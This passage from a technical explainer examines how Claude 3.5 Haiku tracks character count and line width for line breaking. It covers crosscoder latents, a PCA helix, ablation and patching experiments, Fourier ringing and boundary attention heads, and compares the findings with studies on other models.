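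### Overlap and dilation

As the character count increases, each latent's average activation rises and then falls, and the next latent's activation starts to rise before the previous one's reaches zero. For most character counts, two latents are active, and sometimes three. Their relative activations can therefore indicate a position within the overlap, as with the eight latents on a circle. Each published curve is scaled to a maximum of 1, so the curves show where each latent is active but not how much it contributes to the reconstruction.

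The ranges become wider at larger counts. If two or three latents are active at each of 150 counts, the ten ranges add up to roughly 300 to 450 characters, an average of 30 to 45 each. The two latents on "called" have ranges of about 20 characters, so some of the latents further along the line must have ranges above the average.

This dilation resembles how people and animals perceive numbers, less precisely as the numbers grow. In the textbook version, the imprecision is proportional to the number, but Haiku's latents seem to widen more slowly. If ten latents had peaks between 5 and 150, spaced in proportion to the count, each peak would be 46% higher than the one before it, and the next peak after 45 would be at about 66. The two latents on "called" are closer together than that, with ranges centred on 45 and 55. These figures are too rough to establish the rate, but Gurnee and colleagues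 also describe the dilation as slow.

The way the model counts is one plausible cause of the widening. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count roughly as the number of tokens times an average token length, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. Small errors in this estimate would add up over a line. If the errors of different tokens were independent, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so it would double between the 5th and the 20th token. The curves would then widen more slowly than in proportion to the character count, but no one has tested whether this explains their shape.

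### Place cells and curve detectors

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten latents to curve detectors in vision models as well as to place cells. A curve detector responds to curves with a certain orientation, and a family of them covers all orientations, much as a set of place cells covers a track. Like the latents, curve detectors and place cells represent a continuous quantity by dividing it into limited ranges.

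The comparison to place cells describes the ten latents' responses well, but it doesn't show that Haiku itself divides a line into ranges. A place cell is a neuron that researchers can record directly. The latents belong to a crosscoder, a separate network trained to be sparse, and sparsity alone can produce localized responses.

In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) demonstrated this with images from a simulated arena. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden neurons on randomly sampled views. Some networks only had to reconstruct the images, while others also had a penalty that pushed the neurons towards sparse, uncorrelated activity. With the penalty, most neurons responded in one or two places in the arena, much as place cells do. Without it, many neurons were active almost everywhere. The penalty therefore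 determined whether individual neurons had separate ranges, but a linear decoder could read the position equally well from both kinds of network.

Amil and colleagues' results match Haiku's latents only partly, because they used a different penalty from those common in language-model dictionaries and the ranges of their neurons barely overlapped. Language models can also divide position into ranges without a dictionary. The ten OPT neurons do this for token position, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report neurons in Gemma 3 4B with peaked tuning curves for character count. Haiku's neurons might do the same, but Gurnee and colleagues studied its latents and attention heads instead.

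The dictionary's training could also contribute to dilation. In another experiment, Amil and colleagues trained autoencoders on sounds. The sparse neurons spread evenly across frequencies that were equally common, but crowded around the more common ones when some occurred more often. Low character counts are more common than high ones, since every line passes through 10 characters and only long lines reach 120. A dictionary might therefore place its latents more densely near the start of the line, regardless of how precisely the model represents each count. However, the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained for each count, without a sparse dictionary, also have wider responses at larger counts. This suggests that at least part of the dilation comes from the model, although low counts were probably more common in the probes' training data too.

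### Is the division canonical?

A dictionary could in principle have divided the line into more or fewer ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same family of latents in dictionaries of three different sizes. All three had latents with very similar ranges, including the slow dilation. The similarities between decoder directions were also fairly consistent, with ringing in each case. They concluded that the division is "in some sense canonical".

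Their suggested reason is that a line has a fixed start. On the circle, turning all eight latents by 10 degrees changes their ranges but not the average error, so no rotation is better than another. A line of text starts at a count of 1, and a latent that covers the start can't shift without leaving a gap or extending past the start. Fixing its range could then determine the ranges of the others, one after another. This remains a hypothesis. Some counts are also more frequent than others, which would break the circle's symmetry too, so the start of the line may not be the only anchor.

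An anchor also doesn't explain why the ranges keep the same width in larger dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues had warned that larger dictionaries might divide common manifolds ever more finely. In one of their simulations, a single manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million discovered only 3 million distinct features. Character count, by contrast, has only ten latents out of 10 million in Haiku's crosscoder. This may be partly because the model's count is imprecise. If its estimate is typically off by 5 characters, latents with ranges of 3 or 4 characters would mostly describe noise.

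Another possible reason is the limit of about two latents per dimension that Michaud and colleagues found for points at varying distances from the centre. The averages for character count lie mostly in six dimensions, which would give a limit of about 12, close to the observed ten. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the latents in those experiments probably formed pairs pointing in opposite directions rather than dividing the points into ranges, and Michaud and colleagues were unsure how curves that ripple through many dimensions would behave.

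In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of latents canonical only if it is unique, complete and made up of units that cannot be broken down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The larger ones contained finer versions of the smaller ones' latents, along with latents for information that the smaller ones had missed. It is therefore notable that three dictionary sizes gave nearly the same ranges.

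A dictionary can change with its random starting weights as well as its size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had more latents in common than TopK SAEs did.

In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Yet the latents in the smaller group spanned much the same subspace each time, which suggests that each run divided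 the same region differently. Dictionaries could likewise all capture the same character-count curve but divide it in different places.

Other evidence is more favourable to the ten latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three sets of starting weights. About 64% of latents recurred in all three runs when 64 could be active at once, but only 3% did when 256 could, and most latents in that setting hardly ever fired. Lim and colleagues were surprised to find that latents whose decoder directions had close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. Overlapping latents along a curve tend to have close neighbours, so they may be more reproducible than most.

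However, the 0.7 threshold is a weak test for such a family. Suppose two dictionaries each have eight latents evenly spaced on a circle, and one set is rotated by half a step. Every latent then has a match 22.5 degrees away, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, and would count as recurring even though all the ranges have moved. Lim and colleagues also found that matched latents usually fire on the same tokens, which makes large shifts unlikely in general, but they did not separately examine families along a curve.

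For character count, comparing the tuning curves, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is more informative. But they had only three dictionaries, all trained by one company on one model, and they report no comparison between dictionaries of the same size with different starting weights. Other laboratories have found related structure but have not made that comparison. T-Tech isolated latents that track position in open models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a smooth character-count curve in Gemma 3 4B, but only around layers 18 to 22, while Haiku's latents appear in layers 1 and 2.

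The type of dictionary may also matter. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several ways of tiling a curve can be equally valid, and that different starting weights may lead to different tilings. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how the latents responded to years. Most of the SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, peaking every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Years are ordered, as character counts are, but these dictionaries did not simply divide them into consecutive ranges.

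### Latents that also depend on line width

Gurnee and colleagues found exceptions to the simple division in Haiku too. Three latents, LCC2.a, LCC2.b and LCC2.c, respond to counts of about 20 to 45. LCC2.a is active at every line width, LCC2.b is more active in wide lines, and LCC2.c is more active when the limit is near. At these counts, a nearby limit means that the line is narrow, so LCC2.b and LCC2.c roughly separate wide lines from narrow ones.

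Training for sparsity encourages dictionaries to learn such combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe a blue square, but two of them have to be active. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. They found such combinations in trained SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. For instance, a GPT-2 latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

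A dictionary with enough latents could combine count and width in the same way. Dividing each into ten ranges would take 20 separate latents or up to 100 combined ones, although some combinations could never occur, such as a count of 120 in a line of width 40. The published example is much milder because it involves only one range of counts, and LCC2.a still covers that range at every width.

The three width-dependent latents all respond to the same stretch of the line, so they don't change the ranges themselves. But they are evidence against treating the ten latents as a complete list of indivisible units. The evidence supports the narrower claim that crosscoders of different sizes, trained on this one model, divide the character count at similar places, though the number of latents for each range can vary.

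## Claude 3.5 Haiku: the curve found by PCA and how well ten latents rebuild it

The way Haiku's ten latents overlap led Gurnee and colleagues to suspect that the latents approximate a continuous curve. To check, they found the curve without using the dictionary, then compared it with a reconstruction from the ten latents.

### From 150 averages to six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's layer-2 residual stream vectors on the rewrapped prose at each character count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components of these 150 averages capture 95% of their variance. They call the space spanned by these six directions the character count subspace.

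The averages trace a twisting curve when taken in order of count. A plot of the first three components resembles a helix, and a plot of the next three shows a more complicated twist. Both plots are partial views of the same six-dimensional curve.

The 95% refers to variance among the averages for different counts. The variance of all activations also includes the spread of individual tokens around the average for their own count. That spread reflects everything else in the stream, such as the meaning of the current word, and is probably much larger than the spread between the averages. If differences between counts made up 2% of the total variance, for example, the six components would capture 1.9% of the total as count information.

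PCA on the averages also gives every count the same weight, even though low counts are more common than high ones.

The difference between averages and individual tokens is easier to see in an open model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues applied the same steps to Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They averaged its layer-5 activations at each count from 1 to 150, and the first three components explained 96.8% of the variance among the averages. As the count increases, the averages rotate in the plane of two components and rise almost steadily along the third, forming a curve close to a helix with one full turn about every 155 characters.

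Individual tokens follow the helix less closely. Todd and colleagues trained three probes to read a helix's coordinates from each token's activation, then compared the results with an ideal helix. For counts from 20 to 150, the ideal helix accounted for only 69% of the variance, even though the probes' directions were chosen for their relation to the count. When counts up to 300 were included, the share dropped to 18%, because the model's curve does not make a second turn within those three dimensions.

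### Rebuilding the curve from ten latents

For the reconstruction test, Gurnee and colleagues kept the ten character-count latents and left out the rest of the 10-million-latent dictionary. If fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i on a token with residual stream vector x, and dᵢ is its decoder direction, the partial reconstruction is

x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f₁₀(x) d₁₀

They computed this for every token, averaged the results at each count, and projected the 150 rebuilt averages into the character count subspace. They also projected the ten decoder directions to see where these lie relative to the curve.

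The rebuilt curve follows the original closely, with mild kinks near the decoder directions. The proportions of neighbouring latents change as the count moves from one decoder direction to the next, so ten directions can approximate 150 averages.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the result to a spline, a curve made of short pieces joined at a few fixed points. Each piece follows a simple formula, and the joins can be visible if neighbouring pieces meet at different angles. The decoder directions act roughly as the fixed points, and the activations determine the path between them.

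The eight latents on a circle from the first section show how the kinks can arise. Just before 45 degrees, the latent at 0 degrees is switching off, so the rebuilt point moves directly away from that latent's direction. Just after 45 degrees, the latent at 90 degrees switches on, and the point moves towards that latent's direction. The path therefore turns abruptly by 90 degrees where the latent at 45 degrees peaks, although the circle has no corner there.

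Haiku's kinks are much milder, probably because its latents overlap more and because averaging blurs the kinks. With more overlap, one latent switching on or off accounts for less of the change. Averaging blurs the kinks because the model's internal estimate varies between tokens with the same true count. At a true count of 40, the estimate may be 35 on one token and 45 on another, so the average mixes reconstructions from both sides of a kink.

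The match is good evidence that the latents and the PCA curve describe the same thing, because Gurnee and colleagues selected the ten latents by how their activations varied with the count, without looking at their decoder directions. Latents selected this way could together have missed a large part of the curve.

But the averages can match more closely than the individual tokens do, because errors partly cancel if the reconstruction is too far along the curve for some tokens and not far enough for others. The projection also hides anything the ten latents add outside the six dimensions. The paper gives no reconstruction error for the ten latents, so "closely" is a judgement from a plot.

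### Why a good linear fit is compatible with a curve

A linear probe can test whether the model stores the count as a quantity along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to the residual stream after layer 1. It predicts the count as w·x + b, where x is the residual stream vector, w is a fixed direction and b is an offset. Its R², the share of the variance in the true counts that the predictions account for, was 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters.

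The averages could lie on a curve and still give such a good fit, because a linear probe measures progress along only one direction. On a helix, for example, height along the axis is exactly proportional to position, however wide the turns are, so a probe that measures height would have an R² of 1.

A curve can pass this test without having a straight axis. For example, a linear probe could be asked to predict the order of 150 points evenly spaced along a half circle. Only the horizontal coordinate is useful, and it follows a cosine, changing slowly near the two ends and quickly in the middle. The best linear fit still has an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986, which is marginally higher than Haiku's.

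Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a more general result. They consider curves whose coordinates are sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. A linear probe can add up these waves in proportions that approximate a straight ramp. On a closed loop, with position x running from −1 to 1, the first three frequencies give

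x ≈ (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx)

This sum has an R² of 0.61 with one frequency, 0.76 with two, and 0.83 with three, which take up six dimensions. Much of the remaining error comes from the point where the loop closes, because the position has to jump from its highest value back to its lowest. An open curve has no such jump, which is why the half circle does much better with a single wave. Karkada and colleagues confirmed on word vectors for historical years that a linear probe can read the year from a curve of this kind, and that the error shrinks as the probe receives more components.

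Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose among 150 possible counts. It takes the dot product of the residual stream vector with a separate weight vector for each count, then converts the 150 results into probabilities. Its root mean squared error after layer 1 is the 5 characters already mentioned, which is close to the error implied by the linear fit. Comparing the two methods' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the count lies on a line or a curve.

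The classifier's weights are more informative. If the averages lay on a straight line and the noise were similar at every count, the weight vectors could also lie on a line, and one principal component would be enough. In Haiku, six components account for 82% of the variance among the 150 weight vectors, compared with 95% for the averages. The figure may be lower for the weights because they also have to cancel unrelated information that overlaps with the count and is mostly absent from the averages.

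Todd and colleagues fitted linear probes to Llama 3.1 8B on text wrapped to 150 characters, using character counts from 20 to 150. The probes worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. If those counts were about equally common, the typical error was around 14 characters, nearly three times the error in Haiku.

Another possible advantage of a curve is that it can represent uncertainty. On a straight line, the midpoint between the vectors for 30 and 60 characters is the vector for 45, so an even split between 30 and 60 would look the same as a confident estimate of 45. On a curve, the midpoint falls inside the bend and is usually shorter than vectors on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues accordingly interpret the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate, and the length of the projection into the subspace as its confidence.

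### Removing the count and replacing it

PCA and the probes cannot show that Haiku uses the curve to predict newlines, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations in two ways and measured the effect on the predictions.

In the first experiment, they removed the top principal components of the averages from the residual stream at a single early layer. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors along those components, the operation replaces each vector x with

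x − V Vᵀ x

which sets its coordinates in the subspace to zero and leaves the rest alone. For comparison, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens.

That difference matters because a subspace can hold several kinds of information, so removing it could damage abilities unrelated to the one under study. Gurnee and colleagues thought this was less likely for character count, because the count is present on nearly every token, which leaves less room for other information in the same subspace. The small effect on other tokens supports their view.

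Todd and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how many characters the model's first predicted newline in each line missed the target width by, allowing for the length of the next word. At a width of 150, removing the top three components at layer 5 increased the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace made no difference. The error increased more in wider lines, and replacing the coordinates with their mean instead of zero gave very similar results.

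They also removed the three directions of their helix probes. This had little effect at line widths up to 150, but the error increased in wider lines. The directions that let a probe read the count most accurately are evidently not the ones the model depends on most, so a high R² is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

Gurnee and colleagues' second experiment replaced the count instead of deleting it. They returned to the aluminum prompt, where the last word, "called", ends at a count of 42 and Haiku correctly predicts a newline. For a range of other counts c, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for c:

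a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

Here a is the token's activation and μ is the average for a given count. They made this change at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because latents for position were active on both. They set the count at "also" 6 characters lower than the count at "called" to keep the two consistent. (With its space, "called" has 7 characters, but a difference of one is well within the model's own error.)

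They did this once with the full average vectors and once with only the part of the difference that lies in the six dimensions. The six-dimensional change was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The substitution leaves the text and its line breaks unchanged, so the limit is still about 50 characters. "Aluminum" and the full stop after it need 10 characters, including the space, so they should fit once the substituted count is 40 or lower.

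The substitution is stronger evidence than the ablation. Deleting a subspace could harm newline prediction just by producing activations that the model never encounters in normal text. The substitution inserts the average for a real count, and its effect on the prediction depends on which count is inserted. However, the average for a high count comes only from wide lines, so it could also carry information about line width. This risk seems small in Haiku because the model represents the width at newline tokens, which the experiment didn't change.

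To study the same question, Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to Llama and adjusted them to bring the averages at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. The average line-breaking error, over widths up to 300, fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on wrapped text reduced it to 4.6.

The result is evidence that the count plays a causal role, but weaker evidence that the helix does. Training the same weights so that a single linear probe gave the right count reduced the error nearly as much, to 7.9. When Todd and colleagues copied only the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on changes outside those coordinates.

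### Where the ringing comes from

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average response of each of the 150 classifier probes at each count. The strongest responses form a diagonal band, and two fainter bands run along each side of it. A probe's response falls as the count moves away from the one it detects, then partly recovers further out.

This ringing also appears in the cosine similarities between the averages, between the probes' weight vectors, and between the ten decoder directions.

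The explanation begins with a simplified case in which the counts form a circle. Suppose we want each point's vector to be similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all others. The desired similarity then depends only on the angle d between two points. In the table of all pairwise similarities, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

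If there are as many dimensions as points, vectors with exactly these similarities exist. With fewer dimensions, the closest approximation, measured by squared error, keeps the matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle. The desired similarity is therefore a sum of cosines, known as a Fourier series:

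f(d) = a₀ + 2a₁ cos d + 2a₂ cos 2d + 2a₃ cos 3d + …

Each frequency n takes up two dimensions, one for cos nθ and one for sin nθ, where θ is a point's angle. Five dimensions therefore have room for the constant and the first two frequencies. The narrower the desired peak, the more equal the weights a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. If they are all 1, the five-dimensional approximation is

1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d

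Dividing by 5, the value at d = 0, gives the cosine similarity:

| Angle between points | 2 cos d | 2 cos 2d | Sum with the constant 1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 1.62 | 0.62 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.62 | −1.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.62 | −1.62 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | −2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The desired similarity was zero everywhere outside a narrow peak. In five dimensions, the peak is much wider. Similarity falls to −0.25 at around 105 degrees, then rises to 0.20 for points on opposite sides of the circle. The higher frequencies in the complete series would cancel this dip and rebound. In a closely related effect, the Gibbs phenomenon, a sharp step gains ripples when a filter removes its high frequencies.

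A broader peak has less weight at the higher frequencies, so cutting them off leaves weaker ringing. If a₂ is 0.5 instead of 1, the sum becomes 1 + 2 cos d + cos 2d. The lowest similarity is then −0.125, at 120 degrees, and the similarity at 180 degrees is zero.

The same truncation produces the ripples in the curve. With all weights equal to 1, the vector for a point at angle θ is

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)

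The second and third entries trace a circle. With the fourth entry plotted as height, the curve rises and falls twice per turn. Every vector has length √5, so the vectors differ only in direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe ringing in terms of the dictionary. With unlimited dimensions, the latents' decoder directions could all be perpendicular to each other. In a small subspace the directions have to overlap, and this interference produces the positive and negative similarities between distant latents.

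Unlike the circle, character count has a start and an end. Karkada and colleagues worked out the equivalent solution for open ranges such as historical years, assuming that similarity decays exponentially with distance. The components are still waves, and the slowest ones still hold the most variance, but the range no longer contains a whole number of cycles of each wave.

The two studies also explain the similarity differently. Gurnee and colleagues start from a need to keep counts distinguishable in a few dimensions. Karkada and colleagues start from the training text, where two years or two months occur together at a rate that depends mainly on the time between them. They show that this regularity alone can produce curves made of waves in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. They did not study character counts, which are values the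 model computes rather than words in the text. The two explanations are compatible, but neither study tested which one accounts for Haiku's curve.

To see how well the wave description fits Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues compared Fourier components with principal components. For the same number of components, the Fourier version explained at most 10% less of the variance. No set of directions could do better than PCA, and fixed waves come fairly close. Gurnee and colleagues note that the waves make no allowance for dilation. They have the same wavelength along the whole line, while Haiku's representation changes more slowly at higher counts. (PCA can itself produce wave-like components from smooth data, a separate problem that affects how much the shape of the plots reveals.)

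When a curve is made of cosine and sine waves, rotating each cosine and sine pair by the right angle moves every point the same distance along the curve, as with the helix in GPT-2's position vectors. A single matrix can therefore turn the vector for any count into the vector for a count a few characters higher. Twisting curves in general don't have this property, but Haiku's curve approximately does, which matters for the attention heads that compare the count with the line width.

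### Points packed onto a sphere

The circulant matrix gives the best solution directly, but training a network involves many small adjustments. Gurnee and colleagues built a physical simulation to test whether ripples would also form gradually. They placed 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions and ordered them in a ring, so that the last point was next to the first. Each point attracted its six closest neighbours on either side in this order and repelled all the others. They chose six to match the probes' error of about 5 characters, since counts that the model can't distinguish don't need to be far apart.

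After every step, the simulation moved the points back onto the sphere. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings. When the sphere had more dimensions or each point attracted fewer neighbours, the curve bent more and the ringing grew stronger. With many points and a very narrow zone of attraction, the curve approaches a space-filling curve.

The published force law does not quite match this description. Inside the zone of attraction, two points that are k places apart in the order and a distance r apart in space attract each other with a force of

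(1 − (k − 1)/2) / r

This is 1/r for immediate neighbours and 0.5/r for the next ones, but it falls to zero at the third neighbour and is negative (repulsive) from the fourth to the sixth. Taken literally, the formula makes each point attract only two neighbours on either side. The general conclusion probably doesn't depend on the exact formula, since Gurnee and colleagues saw ripples across a range of zone widths. However, the match with the probe error is loose.

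In three dimensions, the best curve resembles the seam of a baseball. Earlier research found curves with this shape in representations of colours ordered by hue, dates of the year and years of the 20th century. Gurnee and colleagues also found it for the row and column numbers of large tables.

The simulation may also help explain why three components capture nearly all the variance in Llama's averages, while Haiku's take six to reach 95%. A model whose estimate is off by 14 characters instead of 5 benefits less from a curve that separates nearby counts, so a single turn of a helix may be enough. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and Todd and colleagues used different text and a deeper layer.

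### Sharpening from layer to layer

If a more precise count requires a more curved representation, the ringing should grow as the model refines its estimate. Gurnee and colleagues trained separate sets of probes after each of Haiku's first four layers (0 to 3) and compared the probes for counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120 with the probes for all other counts. With each layer, the central peak of similarity narrowed and the secondary peaks rose, as expected from the truncated series when higher frequencies gain weight.

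The attention heads seem to cause much of this sharpening. Each important layer-0 head writes along a nearly straight ray in the space of the first three principal components of the probe weights. The rays point in different directions and the heads respond to different parts of the line of text, so their outputs sum to a curve. The layer-1 heads take this first estimate of the character count and the token lengths as input, and each head's output is already curved.

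To measure the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues compared the summed head outputs with the probes and took the best-matching count as the prediction. Five layer-0 heads gave an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers gave 0.97. Unexplained variance fell from 7% to 3%, so the typical error shrank by about a third.

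## Claude 3.5 Haiku: comparing the character count with the line width

To determine where a line should end, Haiku has to compare the character count with the line width. Attention heads make this comparison, which Gurnee and colleagues describe both as products of latents and as the rotation of one curve onto another.

### Other quantities that latents tile

The ten character-count latents are one of several families. Another family responds at newline tokens to the number of characters since the previous newline, which is the length of the line that just ended. Its tuning curves tile the range of line widths in much the same way.

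These latents measure a line's actual length, which is often a little below the limit. In the chemistry prompt, for example, the second line is 3 characters short of the limit. If the model compared the current line with only that line, it would calculate that 5 more characters fit after "called" instead of 8. The model might instead use the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent lines. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine which.

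About a third of the way through the model, another family of latents responds to the number of characters remaining in the line, regardless of how long the next word is. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

A related family of latents is active after a line has ended early and indicates how much room was left. These latents contribute little to line breaking but help predict the next word. If a line with a limit of 50 characters ends at 42, the next word probably has at least 8 letters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fitted.

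Layer 0 also has latents for short, medium and long tokens. Some tokens activate both the medium and the long latent, and some common tokens activate none of these latents. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a common token often has its own latent, whose decoder direction already includes the token's length. Anyone who collected only the length latents would miss the length of those common tokens, even though the model's embeddings contain it.

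Haiku has similar families of latents for tables. Markdown, a plain-text format, separates table cells with vertical bars, and some of Haiku's latents are active on the bars of a particular row or column. Gurnee and colleagues found them using only 20 synthetic tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested 2,000 tables on two Gemma 2 models with public SAEs. They selected the 20 latents whose average activation varied most with the row number, then counted those whose peak was more than three times their mean. At the best layer, 8 of the 20 met this threshold in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one. The latents mostly marked the first row and did little to separate the others, so they only partly tile the rows in these models.

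### The comparison as products of latents

An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by computing a score. It multiplies the current token's residual stream vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the earlier token's vector y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is their dot product:

score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y)

A softmax then turns the scores for all available tokens into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

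Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to express the score in terms of latents. A dictionary approximates x as a sum of decoder directions dᵢ with activations fᵢ, and y as a sum of directions eⱼ with activations gⱼ. Multiplying out the dot product gives one term for every pair of latents:

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (W_Q dᵢ)·(W_K eⱼ)

Other terms cover the dictionary's offsets and reconstruction errors. The last factor in each product depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every text. The activations determine which pairs contribute on a given token.

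Gurnee and colleagues used this method to investigate why latents at earlier newlines influenced the prediction of a new one. The most important latent at the newline was one for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". The most important at the current token was one for a character count of 35–50, probably the same latent they label 35–55 elsewhere. When both are active, the score rises and the head attends more to the newline.

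A single pair of latents indicates only roughly how many characters remain before the limit. The same two latents activate for a count of 35 in a line of width 60, which leaves 25 characters, and for a count of 50 in a line of width 50, which leaves none. The model gets a more precise comparison from the neighbouring latents, whose activations change as the count and the width change within their ranges. Other line widths require different pairs.

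If two or three width latents are active at a newline, as with the character-count latents, each comparison involves four to nine products. If there are ten width latents in total, the same as the number of character-count latents, a full description of one head needs a table of 100 fixed factors.

Even a complete table would not fully explain where the head attends, because the softmax makes the attention on each token depend on the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues point out that a head may attend to one token because the others have low scores. Their method calculates those scores, including negative contributions, but researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand.

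### The comparison as a rotation

For the geometric account, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, in addition to their 150 probes for character count. They multiplied the count probes by a head's query matrix, W_Q, and the width probes by its key matrix, W_K, to see how the head compares every count with every width.

In the residual stream, the probe for each character count is most similar to the probe for the equal line width, but their cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25. After the multiplication, the similarity peaks at about 1, when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head therefore attends to a newline when the current line is almost as long as the one that ended there. Gurnee and colleagues call such heads boundary heads. For a randomly chosen head in the same layer, the two sets of probes were almost unrelated.

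A circle illustrates the calculation. Let the count i and the width k both be points on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk. If W_Q turns the count forward by an angle of ωδ, the dot product is

cos ω(k − i − δ)

This depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and is highest when k − i equals the offset δ. The same rotation therefore works at every line width.

In Haiku, the curves for character count and line width lie in largely separate parts of the residual stream, so rotation within a fixed space can't alone explain the increase in similarity from 0.25 to 1. W_Q and W_K have to bring the curves into the same part of the head's query and key space. That space normally has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so the matrices also discard most of the other information in the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use "twisting" to mean the shift of one curve along the other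 once they share a space.

The ringing in the character-count curve carries over to the scores, so they can have a small secondary peak at a newline that ends a much longer or shorter line. This has little effect on attention because of the softmax. If two newlines have similarities of 1 and 0.2, and the head multiplies similarities by 10 to get its scores, the first receives e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much attention as the second.

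Bassi and Tomar looked for twisting in other models. For each head, they compared the distances between a curve's points in the residual stream with the distances between the same points in the head's query space. The twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so a pure rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged, would score zero. For levels of indentation in Python code, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma 2 models. This is evidence that some heads in Qwen3-4B reshape the indentation curve, but it doesn't show whether they align it with a second curve, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

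### Why one dimension is not enough

If the model stored the count along one straight line and the width along another, as i·u and k·v for fixed directions u and v, the score would be their product, ik, times a constant. The table compares this product with the score from the circle, for an offset of 5 and a circle that takes 300 characters to complete:

| Line width | Character count | Characters remaining | Product | Score on the circle |
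|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 145 | 5 | 21,750 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 20 | 130 | 3,000 | −0.87 |

The product is higher for a wide line that has barely started than for a narrow line that is nearly full. For any given width, it increases with the count, so it has no peak near the limit. The circle gives the same score whenever 5 characters remain.

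One circle still separates nearby offsets poorly, since it gives 0.87 when 30 characters remain. Adding waves that complete two and three turns over the same 300 characters, with equal weight, lowers that score to 0.46 and leaves the peak at 1. The three waves take up six dimensions, as many as the character count subspace has. The head can rotate each wave by its own angle so that all three peak at the same offset.

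Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code would fail because of the product. This slightly overstates the problem, because a head can also use constants, such as a bias or the average content of the stream, to compute i − k from two one-dimensional codes. That score depends only on the distance to the limit, but it rises steadily until the line is full, so a head could not respond most strongly when, for example, 10 characters remain.

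Their other argument, that counts on a straight line would crowd together, doesn't have this weakness. The model rescales the residual stream before each attention block, so crowding depends mainly on the angles between counts. A straight line of any length spans less than 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so 150 counts along it would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

### Several heads with different offsets

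Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads in more than one layer. The heads in a set rotate the count by different amounts, so each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit.

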